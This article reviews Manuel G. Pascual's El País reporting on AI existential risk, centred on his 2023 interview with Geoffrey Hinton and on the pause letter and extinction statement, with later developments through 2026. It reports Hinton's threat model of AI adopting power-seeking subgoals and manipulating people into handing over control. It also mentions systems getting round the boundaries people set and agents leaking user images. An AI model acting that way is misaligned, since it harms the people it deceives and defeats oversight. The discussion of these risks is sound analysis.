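# Manuel G. Pascual's reporting on AI existential risk and the open letters of 2023

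## The reporter and the warnings of spring 2023

Manuel G. Pascual covers technology for El País, a Spanish daily newspaper that also publishes an edition in English. In the spring of 2023 El País, like much of the world's press, followed a public dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, started the dispute in March with an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for at least six months. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) that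 listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected that such warnings drew attention away from the harm AI was already causing.

Pascual entered the dispute most directly with a long interview with Hinton, which El País published on 7 May. *Algorismes responsables?*, Roger Manau's teaching dossier for the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB), reprinted the whole Spanish text under Pascual's name. Colleagues and outside contributors wrote much of El País's other coverage, and some of it has no byline.

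### GPT-4 and the order of events

GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of writing to produce text. OpenAI released it in March 2023 with Microsoft's backing. Its ability to hold human-sounding conversations, compose songs and summarise long documents had captivated users, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*. The Future of Life Institute's letter requested a pause only for systems "more powerful than GPT-4", according to the copy that circulated on a mailing list of Nexa, a research centre at the Polytechnic University of Turin.

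The signatories were worried about the successors to OpenAI's model and how soon they would arrive. They were not asking OpenAI to withdraw the model itself. Competition increased that worry. Hinton told Pascual that Google had built good chatbots but kept them from the public out of concern for the consequences, and that it had to respond once Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing.

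| Date (2023) | Event | Article with Pascual's byline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | | On Jonathan Crary, an American critic of the internet |
| 28 March | | On resignations from Spain's AI Advisory Council |
| 29 March | El País and Reuters report the pause letter | |
| 22 April | | On Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and the regulation of AI |
| 1 May | The New York Times publishes an interview with Hinton about leaving Google | |
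| 7 May | | Interview with Hinton, in Spanish |
| 12 May | | The same interview, in English |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |

Prakash (2023) reported Hinton's departure in Fortune on 1 May, in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (2023) reported a day later that Hinton had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without having to think about the effect on an employer.

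The dates of Pascual's first three articles come from CILAC, a Latin American science forum whose website carries the name of UNESCO's Montevideo office. These may be the dates CILAC posted the articles, and El País could have printed them a little earlier, but two of the three predate the news of the pause letter either way. The 28 March article covered three advisers who resigned in protest at a scientific agreement between Spain and the United Arab Emirates, a dispute about ethics and government policy rather than extinction. Pascual was therefore already writing about the conduct of governments and companies when the extinction debate reached the front pages.

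### Existential risk, loss of control and present harms

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss has to be permanent, a war that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild. Rule by machines that nobody could ever remove would be one, even if everyone survived. In the introduction to the interview of 7 May, Pascual gave a blunt example, writing that Hinton had come to believe the technology could end civilisation in a matter of years. Hinton gave no figure for how likely that was.

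Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct. Hinton gave the example of a robot soldier. An army that wants an effective one has a reason to let it form its own goals, and a clever enough machine would soon work out that more power makes those goals easier to reach. This is one route to an existential catastrophe, and the one Hinton focused on, but a system that people can no longer correct might do only limited damage. People could also, in principle, cause a catastrophe with an AI that obeyed them perfectly.

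Present harms are the damage that AI systems and the companies behind them already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. Manau's dossier includes a Spanish case from an October 2021 article in the newspaper La Vanguardia. In February 2018, a woman in Castellón told the police that her husband was threatening her. The officers ran her answers through VioGén, a program that helps the police estimate the risk of repeated gender violence, and it rated the situation as minor. A judge relied on that rating and refused her request for a restraining order. Seven months later, the man murdered the couple's two daughters, aged six and two.

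One case cannot establish how often VioGén is wrong, and a judge, not the program, refused the order. Still, officials' trust in a score was enough to bring the case about, without a machine smarter than a human. Such cases were a large part of what critics of the extinction debate had in mind. La Vanguardia also reported a more favourable result from Catalonia, where the justice department has used a program called e-Riscanvi since 2009 to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. After a sixteen-month trial on 675 prisoners, with a control group of 225, the Catalan authorities put the program's reliability at 75 per cent, against 67 per cent for clinical judgement alone. The same authorities use the program, so their figure calls for some caution.

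Surveillance can cause trouble even when a system works as its owners wish. Since 2016, cameras at Méndez Álvaro in Madrid, the largest bus station in Spain, had compared every visitor's face with a police database of suspects. About 20 million travellers a year passed through, La Vanguardia wrote, and very few knew their faces were being checked.

Some people belong to both the camp that puts existential risk first and the camp that puts present harms first. Hinton listed false news, lost jobs and a widening gap between rich and poor as imminent dangers before telling Pascual that he was concentrating on a different one. In the same week, on 3 May, El País also ran an opinion article that was not by Pascual. Its English version, ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives priority to "stopping abusive practices" and to the social harm that AI companies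 cause, and treats the fear of an apocalypse as sensationalism.

### Pascual's post and bylines

Three years before the pause letter, Pascual was *jefe de redacción*, roughly managing editor, of El País Retina, the newspaper's magazine on digital transformation. The masthead of El País Retina's *La pandemia que nos obligó a ser virtuales* (2020), the May issue, lists Pascual in that post and as a member of the editorial committee. The June issue, El País Retina (2020), also lists Pascual in the post.

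The magazine's May issue included a home gym, flying cars, a guide to 5G and the philosopher Srećko Horvat, who feared that the coronavirus crisis would damage democracy. It also had a short item on "enchanted determinism", a term that the researchers Campolo and Crawford coined for the habit of treating deep learning, the technique behind modern neural networks, as a kind of magic. They argued that this awe allows power without responsibility, because when a machine sorts people for loans or singles them out, everyone accepts the verdict even though nobody can explain it. Pascual's post as an editor does not make these items his own writing, but they suggest that AI's present harms were familiar material at the magazine well before ChatGPT.

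Pascual appears as Manuel G. Pascual in El País Retina and Manau, and as Manu González Pascual in CILAC. Manu is a common short form of Manuel, and Spaniards normally have two surnames, so the G. could easily stand for González. The magazine's mastheads make this close to certain, because Pascual's e-mail name there is "mgonzalezp", which reads as a first initial, a first surname and the initial of a second. The web editor, Guillermo Vega, is listed as "gsanchezv", which apparently follows the same pattern. Neither El País Retina nor CILAC states outright that the two bylines belong to one journalist, but the names and the subject matter fit, and there is little reason to doubt it.

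CILAC lists four articles under the longer form, from December 2022 to April 2023. The earliest is science reporting about a program from Google's DeepMind that had learned to play the board game Stratego like an expert human. The later three cover Crary, who blames the internet for its part in an unsustainable form of capitalism; the Spanish resignations; and Ramos, who wants technology to meet quality standards before sale, as medicines do. In October 2024, Pascual (2024) interviewed the philosopher Adela Cortina about her book on ethics and ideology in AI. Ethics and regulation recur across these pieces, while the Hinton interview is the one mainly about existential danger.

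### Where the articles survive

The coverage first appeared in El País's Spanish edition, and the English edition published the Hinton interview five days after the Spanish edition did. Other organisations have copied or translated individual articles, and the copies vary considerably in how much they preserve. Manau's reprint is the most reliable because it includes the full text, a byline and a date. It also keeps the interview's links to earlier El País articles.

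Two of those links lead to El País's reports on the pause letter, from 29 March, and on Hinton's departure, from 2 May. Others lead to an article on the hidden danger of ChatGPT and to one about why so many people believed a fake photograph of the pope in a white coat. The addresses contain a date and words from the headline but no author, so a link in Pascual's interview doesn't show that Pascual wrote the article it leads to. The two news reports therefore count only as El País's coverage.

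The Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (IHU), part of the Jesuit university Unisinos in Brazil, publishes Portuguese translations of foreign press articles with a credit line near the top. It carries the Cortina interview in full, with a credit line giving Manuel G. Pascual, El País and 11 October 2024. IHU also translated the Hinton interview. Its title is in the reading list below an article by Edelberto Behs on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but the list names Hinton and not the interviewer.

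El País' *Os principais criadores da IA alertam para o perigo de extinção* (2023), IHU's version of the newspaper's 30 May report on the extinction statement, has a credit line that gives the newspaper and the date but no author. IHU names reporters elsewhere, so El País may well have run the report unsigned. That is a guess, and it is no reason to credit the report to Pascual.

CILAC provides the least text. Its author page has a headline and a one-sentence summary for each of the four articles, and does not name the newspaper they came from. The English is probably a machine translation, because the two articles from March have "Sea" as the month, and *mar* is both the Spanish abbreviation for March and the Spanish word for sea. IHU's version of the extinction report calls the Center for AI Safety the "Center for AI Security", perhaps because Spanish and Portuguese each use a single word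 for safety and security. Such errors are much harder to spot in a quotation than in a date or a name, so an argument that depends on the exact wording of a translated sentence deserves some suspicion.

These collections include four articles by Pascual from March to December 2023: pieces on Crary, the Spanish advisers and Ramos, and an interview with Hinton. A technology reporter on a daily newspaper writes many more than four articles in ten months, so these are too few to show how Pascual divided attention between the two camps. The Hinton interview allows a much closer reading than the others, but most of the words in an interview are the guest's. Pascual's own choices show mainly in the introduction and the questions, including the decision to ask Hinton why he had not signed the pause letter.

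## Loss of control: the interview with Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was 75 and a vice-president of engineering at Google when he resigned. He thought The New York Times's article of 1 May 2023 implied that he had left to criticise the company, and he corrected this on Twitter the same day. He said he had wanted to speak freely and that Google had "acted very responsibly", according to Deutsche Welle's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). On 5 May he told Bennett and Cuevas, of the American television programme PBS NewsHour, that Google had not stopped him from speaking, but that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves.

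Hinton was not a whistleblower, since he did not accuse Google of anything or reveal a secret project. The weight of his warning therefore depends on his knowledge of neural networks and on his argument, which Pascual's interview covers at some length.

### Why digital intelligence might be better

Pascual spoke to Hinton by video link at his home in London. The text Manau reprinted has fourteen questions and one short remark from Pascual. In his introduction, Pascual wrongly credits Hinton with originating the idea of a neural network in 1972. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of artificial neurons in 1943. The mistake makes Hinton sound more like a lone inventor than he was, but it doesn't affect the argument.

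Pascual began by asking what dangers AI posed. Hinton listed a few imminent ones, then said he had changed his mind over the previous few months. He had always assumed that AI researchers were imitating the brain and falling short of it, but he now suspected that digital intelligence might be better than the brain's.

Asked why, Hinton pointed out that many copies of one model can run on different computers, learn from different data, and share what they learn with each other. They do this by sharing their parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network.

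Suppose two computers hold identical copies of a toy model with two parameters, 2.0 and 5.0. Copy A trains on medical reports, which raises its first parameter by 0.4. Copy B trains on weather records, which lowers its second parameter by 0.2. The computers exchange these changes and apply both, so each copy now has the parameters 2.4 and 4.8. Copy A benefits from the weather records without having processed any of them. Real training involves billions of parameters or more, usually averages the changes, and repeats the exchange many times.

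If 10,000 copies are each given a thousand different pages, every copy ends up drawing on ten million pages. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton told the BBC that the copies were like 10,000 people who all immediately knew whatever one of them had learned. People can't share knowledge this way because every brain is wired differently. Hinton told Pascual that a detailed map of his neural connections would be of no use to anyone else.

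This part of the argument is sound, but the claim about speed needs qualifying. Hinton said the copies know "instantly" what the others have learned, which describes training better than ordinary use. In 2023, a copy of ChatGPT did not change its parameters while talking to a user, and the other copies learned nothing from the conversation until OpenAI used the text in a later round of training.

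Pascual then asked why Hinton had reached this conclusion only now, after decades in the field. Hinton answered that he had been trying to work out how a brain could use the learning procedures behind systems like ChatGPT, and had come to think that the brain's own method was probably less efficient. He told Bennett and Cuevas that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and runs on 30 watts, while a large model has about one trillion and draws something like a megawatt in training. Despite having fewer connections, the model holds far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to Hinton that it had the better learning algorithm.

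That inference is weaker than the point about copying. Hinton himself told Pascual that ChatGPT sees thousands of times more data than any human. The machine may store more knowledge per connection, but a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text and on very little power. Which is more "efficient" depends on the measure, and Pascual did not ask Hinton about this.

The interviewer then asked, more sceptically, whether AI could really be intelligent if it didn't understand what words mean and had no intuition. Hinton replied by posing a choice between two absurd claims, that all cats are female and all dogs male, or the reverse. Most people in our culture would pick the first, he said, because of the stereotypes they attach to each animal. He said logic can't produce that answer, which comes from large patterns of neural activity, some more alike than others, and that deep learning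 works in the same way.

The puzzle is a good reply to the part about intuition. It is a weaker reply to the part about meaning, since a system could associate cats with femininity and still have a poor grasp of what a cat is. The example is also a gender stereotype. A model that learns by association will also learn prejudices, which is a large part of the case about present harms, but neither man mentioned this.

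### From intelligence to power

Hinton used to think that AI would need 30 to 50 years to overtake human intelligence. When Pascual asked for his current estimate, he said five to 20 years. Pascual remarked that this was just around the corner, and Hinton replied that he had little confidence in the forecast because he had apparently been wrong the first time.

The next question was whether AI would develop goals of its own, which matters because intelligence alone does not make a machine dangerous. Hinton called this perhaps the greatest danger. Evolution gave people built-in goals, such as avoiding injury and eating enough. Engineers build AI systems, which need not have any innate goals, so somebody has to make sure that the goals they acquire are good for people. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

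With Pascual, Hinton illustrated it with the robot soldier, which may leave the impression that the trouble starts with a warlike government. The version he gave Bennett and Cuevas two days earlier needs no such government:

1. People give a system a harmless goal and let it create subgoals, as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first has to find a taxi.
2. More power and control make almost any goal easier to reach.
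3. A clever system will notice this and adopt "get more power" as a subgoal.
4. Since it is much smarter than people and has learned from everything they have written, it may manipulate them into handing the power over.

Hinton compared the people in the last step to a two-year-old whom a parent asks to choose between peas and cauliflower. The child doesn't realise it could refuse both.

The second step is hard to deny. The argument can fail at the third, because a system could benefit from power without tending to seek it. Engineers might train away any such tendency or limit a system's options. Hinton would presumably reply that nobody knew how to do this reliably for something smarter than its makers, which is the last premise of his case. He told Pascual that people had built machines stronger than themselves and stayed in control, but had no experience with smarter ones.

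### "Completely naive"

Over a thousand experts had signed the pause letter, and Pascual asked why Hinton had not. Hinton called the idea "completely naive", in the English wording that Mammoth Times carried from Fox Business. He argued that companies compete, and that even if they could agree to stop, countries would not. He doubted that China would stop if the United States did. He credited the letter with drawing attention to the problem. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* gives the same reasoning. It also includes the view of Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who was then chief scientist at OpenAI, that OpenAI would not solve the problem by halting research.

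Hinton doubted that the letter would succeed, but he apparently did not object to its aim. Less than a week earlier, he had told The New York Times that scientists should not expand AI further "until they have understood whether they can control it", as DW reported. That is close to what the signatories wanted, but without the six-month limit. Pascual could have asked him how the two statements fit together.

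Hinton used nuclear weapons as a comparison in two ways that week. He told Pascual that nuclear treaties had been possible because everyone understood that everyone would lose a nuclear war, but that AI would be much harder because it is very difficult to check whether someone is working on it. He told Bennett and Cuevas that a machine takeover threatens the Chinese, Americans and Europeans alike, so countries could cooperate as they had against nuclear war. The statements are compatible if countries cooperate on research into controlling AI, since they can share that research without checking that their rivals have stopped work, whereas a pause would require such checks.

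Hinton proposed putting as much effort into making AI safe as into developing it, and having many very intelligent people work on containing it while it was still less intelligent than they were. He said everybody knows the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, even if some interests stand in the way, but he knew of no such remedy for AI. "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push," he said at an event that MIT Sloan covered.

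Hinton also could not say who would make sure the extra work on safety was done. When Pascual asked what should happen now, Hinton wondered how a capitalist system could achieve it and said he didn't know. When Pascual asked about governments, Hinton said that American politics could not even keep assault rifles from teenagers. His one concrete proposal for a law was that governments should require every fake image to be labelled. That would help against disinformation, which is a present harm, but would do nothing about loss of control.

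### What Pascual pressed and what passed

Pascual's sharper questions were about meaning and intuition, the open letter Hinton had not signed, and whether private companies were part of the problem. His last question was about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Hinton separated the debate over whether machines will become clever enough to take over from the one over whether they are conscious, and said that only the first interested him. But he found it odd that so many people were certain machines are not conscious when they could not define the word.

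Pascual left other claims unchallenged. Hinton volunteered that Yann LeCun, a colleague he respects and with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, thought his warnings made no sense. Pascual's next question was about the letter, so readers never learn why LeCun disagreed. Pascual also did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. Hinton allowed that there might be no way to avoid a bad end, and in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* he said that nobody really knew what would happen. Pascual's introduction, which refers to the end of civilisation "in a matter of years", is therefore stronger than the printed answers. Hinton guessed that machines would overtake people in five to 20 years, but he gave no date for anything worse. Pascual may have asked follow-up questions that El País didn't print.

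Present harms came up mainly because Hinton mentioned them. Pascual's opening question allowed for any kind of danger, but Hinton spent only a few sentences on the imminent ones, and Pascual did not return to them. Discrimination and surveillance do not come up, though Hinton had mentioned bias and discrimination to PBS two days earlier.

### Marx's objection and Hinton's answers

Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, objected to the attention Hinton was getting in the newsletter Disconnect on 5 May, two days before Pascual's interview appeared. Marx complained that the press was following Hinton in focusing on an imagined future instead of the harm AI was already doing. Marx listed the power that AI gives employers over employees, its use against marginalised communities, and its possible environmental effects. Marx called the idea that machines were about to become more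 intelligent than people a "fantasy", and argued that convincing text from ChatGPT was no sign that it could think.

Bennett put a similar complaint to Hinton in the PBS interview that day. Hinton said he didn't want to distract from the other risks, which were very important and also needed work. He wanted to add one more, partly because he thought countries could cooperate on it. This is a fair answer about his intentions, but it doesn't address Marx's point about the press, because a newspaper has limited room and Hinton's resignation was filling a lot of it whatever he intended.

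Critics who had worked at Google had a more personal grievance. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of its AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade there, especially after Timnit Gebru lost her job in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models before they became commercial products. Asked about this on CNN, Hinton said that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. He later explained that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he kept quiet about the dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He stood by his ranking of the dangers, but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

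Gary Marcus, a scientist who had often quarrelled with Hinton, concluded in *AI risks, short-term and long* that the two of them now agreed AI posed serious risks in both the short and long term. The post includes a reply from Hinton.

Marx was not persuaded, and returned to the subject in Disconnect in October 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. This time Marx accused him of falling for the ELIZA effect, the habit, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, of reading human qualities into a program. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had told Marx that people like Hinton would rather fight an imaginary villain than look at their own part in current harms.

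Much of this disagreement is about how likely extinction is. Hinton ranks dangers by how much people could lose, which puts extinction first. That ranking is a poor guide to what anyone should work on if the chance of extinction is close to zero, as Marx believes. If the chance is appreciable, Marx's list of harms is still accurate, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk of extinction.

### The argument in 2026

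Marx's judgement of the technology is out of date, because "convincing text" no longer describes what it does. On 6 October 2026 Hinton told Nayeema Raza, host of *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, about giving GPT an idea he had 30 years earlier for an algorithm. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, the model designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes. The work would once have taken a week. Hinton still chose the problem and judged what the results meant, and a machine that can do this is some way from surpassing people at everything.

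The premise about copies needs no revision, since it rests on how digital computers work. Hinton's timetable has, if anything, shortened. Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that in April 2025 Hinton saw a good chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within ten years. In the conversation with Raza, he gave governments perhaps one or two years to prepare if models keep improving quickly and begin to help build their successors. A month later he shared the stage at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, wrote of a "three-year alarm bell". These are estimates of different things and don't make a trend, but none is longer than what he told Pascual.

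Hinton has, if anything, become gloomier about containment. In September 2026 he said that even without a bad actor, an AI may derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people". *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported the remark the day after Fortune ran a story about rogue OpenAI agents that had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The leak was a company's failure to keep its own agents within limits, not a bid for power by the agents. Hinton told Raza that he had seen systems get round the boundaries people set for them.

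In 2023 Hinton had no remedy, but by December 2025 he had tentatively proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would not want to stop caring about people. He told Zhao (2025) that human oversight alone would not be enough, and that only other "AI mothers" could restrain one that went wrong. This abandons much of the advice in El País, which was that people should keep control themselves. It also leaves the alignment problem unsolved, since that problem was always how to give a machine the goals one wants it to have.

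Hinton now favours making companies prove that a powerful model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must with a new medicine, 虎嗅网 reported. A Senate briefing in September had left him slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, in October he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, and answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. He still has doubts about companies, and complains that they look to short-term profits, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*.

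The biggest change since the interview with Pascual concerns the pause. Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton joined those calls in September 2026, saying that the risk of losing control was significant and that experts were only guessing at the odds. He has not quite taken back "completely naive", because he wants AI slowed rather than stopped, and he told Raza a few weeks later that it will not stop. But one of his two reasons for the phrase was the rivalry between companies, which now looks less fixed. According to the Channel 4 News coverage linked by Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have backed the call. Hinton's other reason was China, which an agreement among American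 executives does not address.

In May 2023 Hinton told PBS that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff", because of what AI could do for medicine and much else. He still praises those uses. But in November 2026 TechRadar used a quote from him as a title, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*.

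## A pause and a warning of extinction: the two open letters

Hinton refused to sign the first open letter of 2023, but his name heads the second. These decisions were consistent because the letters had little in common beyond alarm about AI.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, a week before newspapers reported it. The signatories argued that AI systems were starting to compete with people at general tasks, while laboratories raced to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. They wrote that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once people had good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks. OpenAI had said that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had arrived.

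The signatories wanted every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

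The first letter presents the dangers as four questions, about propaganda and untruth, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. Propaganda and untruth were already doing harm in 2023, and job automation was at least a near danger. The letter does not use the word "extinction", but the American think tank Brookings later quoted only the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control as its "animating concern", which makes it look much more like the second letter than it was.

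The signatories did not define "more powerful", name anyone to verify the pause, or estimate how likely any of the dangers was. Nuria Oliver, the scientific director of the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, asked in El País what the threshold could mean when OpenAI disclosed so little about GPT-4's capabilities. Her question was fair, and the institute could have proposed a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, as the European Union's AI Act later did for one of its thresholds.

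More than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter by 29 March. Kahn (2023), in Fortune, named among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A week later the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023) reported more than 5,500 signatories, led by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also named Carles Sierra, a Spaniard who directs an AI research institute. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

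The early list of signatories was unreliable. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters or malicious users added the names of people who had not signed. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted this on 31 March, said that it had improved its checks, and added that not all signatories agreed with every word. Yudkowsky (2023), who was more worried than the signatories, refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that he thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too little.

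### What the extinction statement left out

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long and proposes no specific measures. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of risks on the same scale. The centre explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts took them seriously.

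The extinction statement had impressive support. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at release. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, which is relevant to Hinton's doubts about China, although two professors cannot commit a government. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which prevented the problem the institute had with false names.

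The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, and does not name anyone who should act. "Global priority" might mean a treaty with inspectors or a modest research budget. People who wanted to ban the strongest systems could sign it alongside people who were building them, and that is roughly what happened. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was more specific in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He wanted cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war, and he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to tackle at the same time. The signatories endorsed only the one-sentence statement.

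### El País's reports

No article on either letter is known to carry Pascual's byline. The headline of the unsigned 30 May report on the extinction statement translates roughly as "The main creators of AI warn of the danger of extinction".

El País opened that report by saying that AI represents a "risk of extinction" comparable to nuclear war or a pandemic, and called this the conclusion of 350 specialists. This is a little stronger than the one-sentence statement they had signed, since a person can want to reduce a risk while thinking it small. The report then quoted the statement and named the three company heads, followed by Hinton and Bengio. Next it gave Altman's remark to the US Senate that if the technology goes wrong it could go very wrong, and a paragraph on the pause letter. It closed with Hinton's comments on the brain and on whether machines would have goals that benefit people.

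Those last quotations are answers to Pascual's questions, so the report contains some of his work even if somebody else compiled it. El País also wrote that Hinton had left Google because he believed the technology might end civilisation within years, "as he confessed" to the newspaper. This is slightly wrong, because the timescale came from Pascual's introduction, not from Hinton's answers.

El País described the pause letter differently from Brookings. It mentioned jobs, disinformation and the race to build uncontrollable minds, but left out the proposed audits, new regulators and government moratorium. The article included no critics of either letter, which is common in a same-day news story, but everyone it quoted was alarmed.

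Four days later, El País's English edition covered the critics in Pérez Colomé's (2023) *Why are the people who pushed for artificial intelligence now signing*, an article organised around five questions, including whether the whole affair was a smokescreen and what would follow if the fears were justified. Pérez Colomé quoted four people who doubted the warnings or the motives behind them, and asked ten academics who had signed for their reasons. He also reported, as the 30 May article had not, that the Future of Life Institute had emailed its own signatories on 19 May, urging them to "join Hinton, Bengio and Amodei" in the coming statement. The two campaigns therefore overlapped, although different organisations ran them.

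### Did the signatories exaggerate?

Gebru and Mitchell answered the pause letter within days, together with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. Their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is the first work in the letter's notes. The four accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but they thought that hype about powerful digital minds overshadowed those proposals, and that the harm came from people and companies using automated systems now.

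Pascual's interview with Hinton did not include Yann LeCun's reasons. LeCun thought superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He said it was premature to discuss making such AI safe before anyone had a design for AI as clever as a dog. Jake Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, went further and told Pérez Colomé that the concept of superintelligence made no sense.

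The signatories' replies were mostly about uncertainty. Andrew Briggs, of Oxford, said the danger had seemed fanciful until recently, but progress was now so fast that safety measures had become urgent. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro in Sweden, worried that people would hand power plants or military systems to programs that nobody really understood. Edoardo Gallo, a Cambridge economist, was fairly sure that the risk of extinction within a century was very low but not zero.

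Pérez Colomé explained this kind of caution with a gun that has three bullets in a 100-round magazine. Most people would not pull the trigger. But the signatories had given no number, and the case for caution depends heavily on whether three in 100 is close to right. Almost any imaginable catastrophe has a chance above zero, so the case also needs something like Hinton's argument about subgoals to show why this one deserves more attention than the others. The statement includes no such argument.

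The critics' doubts about AI capabilities have held up badly. Altman said in 2023 that a system unable to discover new fundamental science could not count as a superintelligence, and that he did not yet know what ideas would lead to one. *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?* (Pascual, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in September 2026, amid accusations of plagiarism. This makes "it doesn't exist yet" a much weaker reason for putting off the discussion, though it does not make extinction likely, since a machine can be brilliant at mathematics and still follow instructions.

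### Money and motives

Some of the suspicion fell on the institute's backers. Reuters, citing the European Union's transparency register, reported that the Musk Foundation was its main funder. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, and in July 2023 he announced a rival company, xAI. A pause that held back OpenAI would have suited him. It is harder to see how a pause would have benefited the thousands of academics who signed.

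The charge fits the second letter better, because signing it did the companies no harm, whereas a pause would have hurt them badly. Pérez Colomé pointed out that a few days before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had published an article comparing the risks of current systems to those of other internet technologies and asking for special rules only for future, far more powerful systems. On a European tour, Altman also said OpenAI might withdraw ChatGPT from the EU if regulation went too far, but he dropped the threat days later. Browning's explanation was that politicians who come to see the models as incomprehensible will need the companies' own experts to help write the rules.

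García-Orosa, González-Arias, Forja-Pena and colleagues likewise suspected, in their study of six Spanish newspapers, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026), that some company representatives promoted long-term risks out of self-interest. The timing and incentives make this plausible for Altman, but it doesn't explain well why Hinton, who had just given up his post at Google, or the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed. If the aim was to stop European regulation, it failed, because the AI Act came into force in August 2024, though the companies may have softened parts of it.

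### Were present harms crowded out?

Oliver's article of 3 May made this case at length. It connected the letter to longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously in moral terms, and said that longtermists imagine trillions of digital people living in a vast simulation. Oliver argued that people who think this way can neglect poverty and inequality today so long as they do not endanger that future. The article also listed problems "noticeably absent" from the letter, among them privacy, discrimination, badly paid data workers, carbon emissions, false output, opaque models and the power of a few companies.

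The list is only partly accurate. The letter does not cover privacy, discrimination, data workers or emissions. But its signatories did ask whether machines should flood information channels with untruth, called for accurate and transparent systems, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Oliver also said that nobody could build a system of governance in six months, when the EU had already spent two years on its law. The signatories had set the six months for the laboratories' safety protocols, and wanted governments to work on regulation at the same time.

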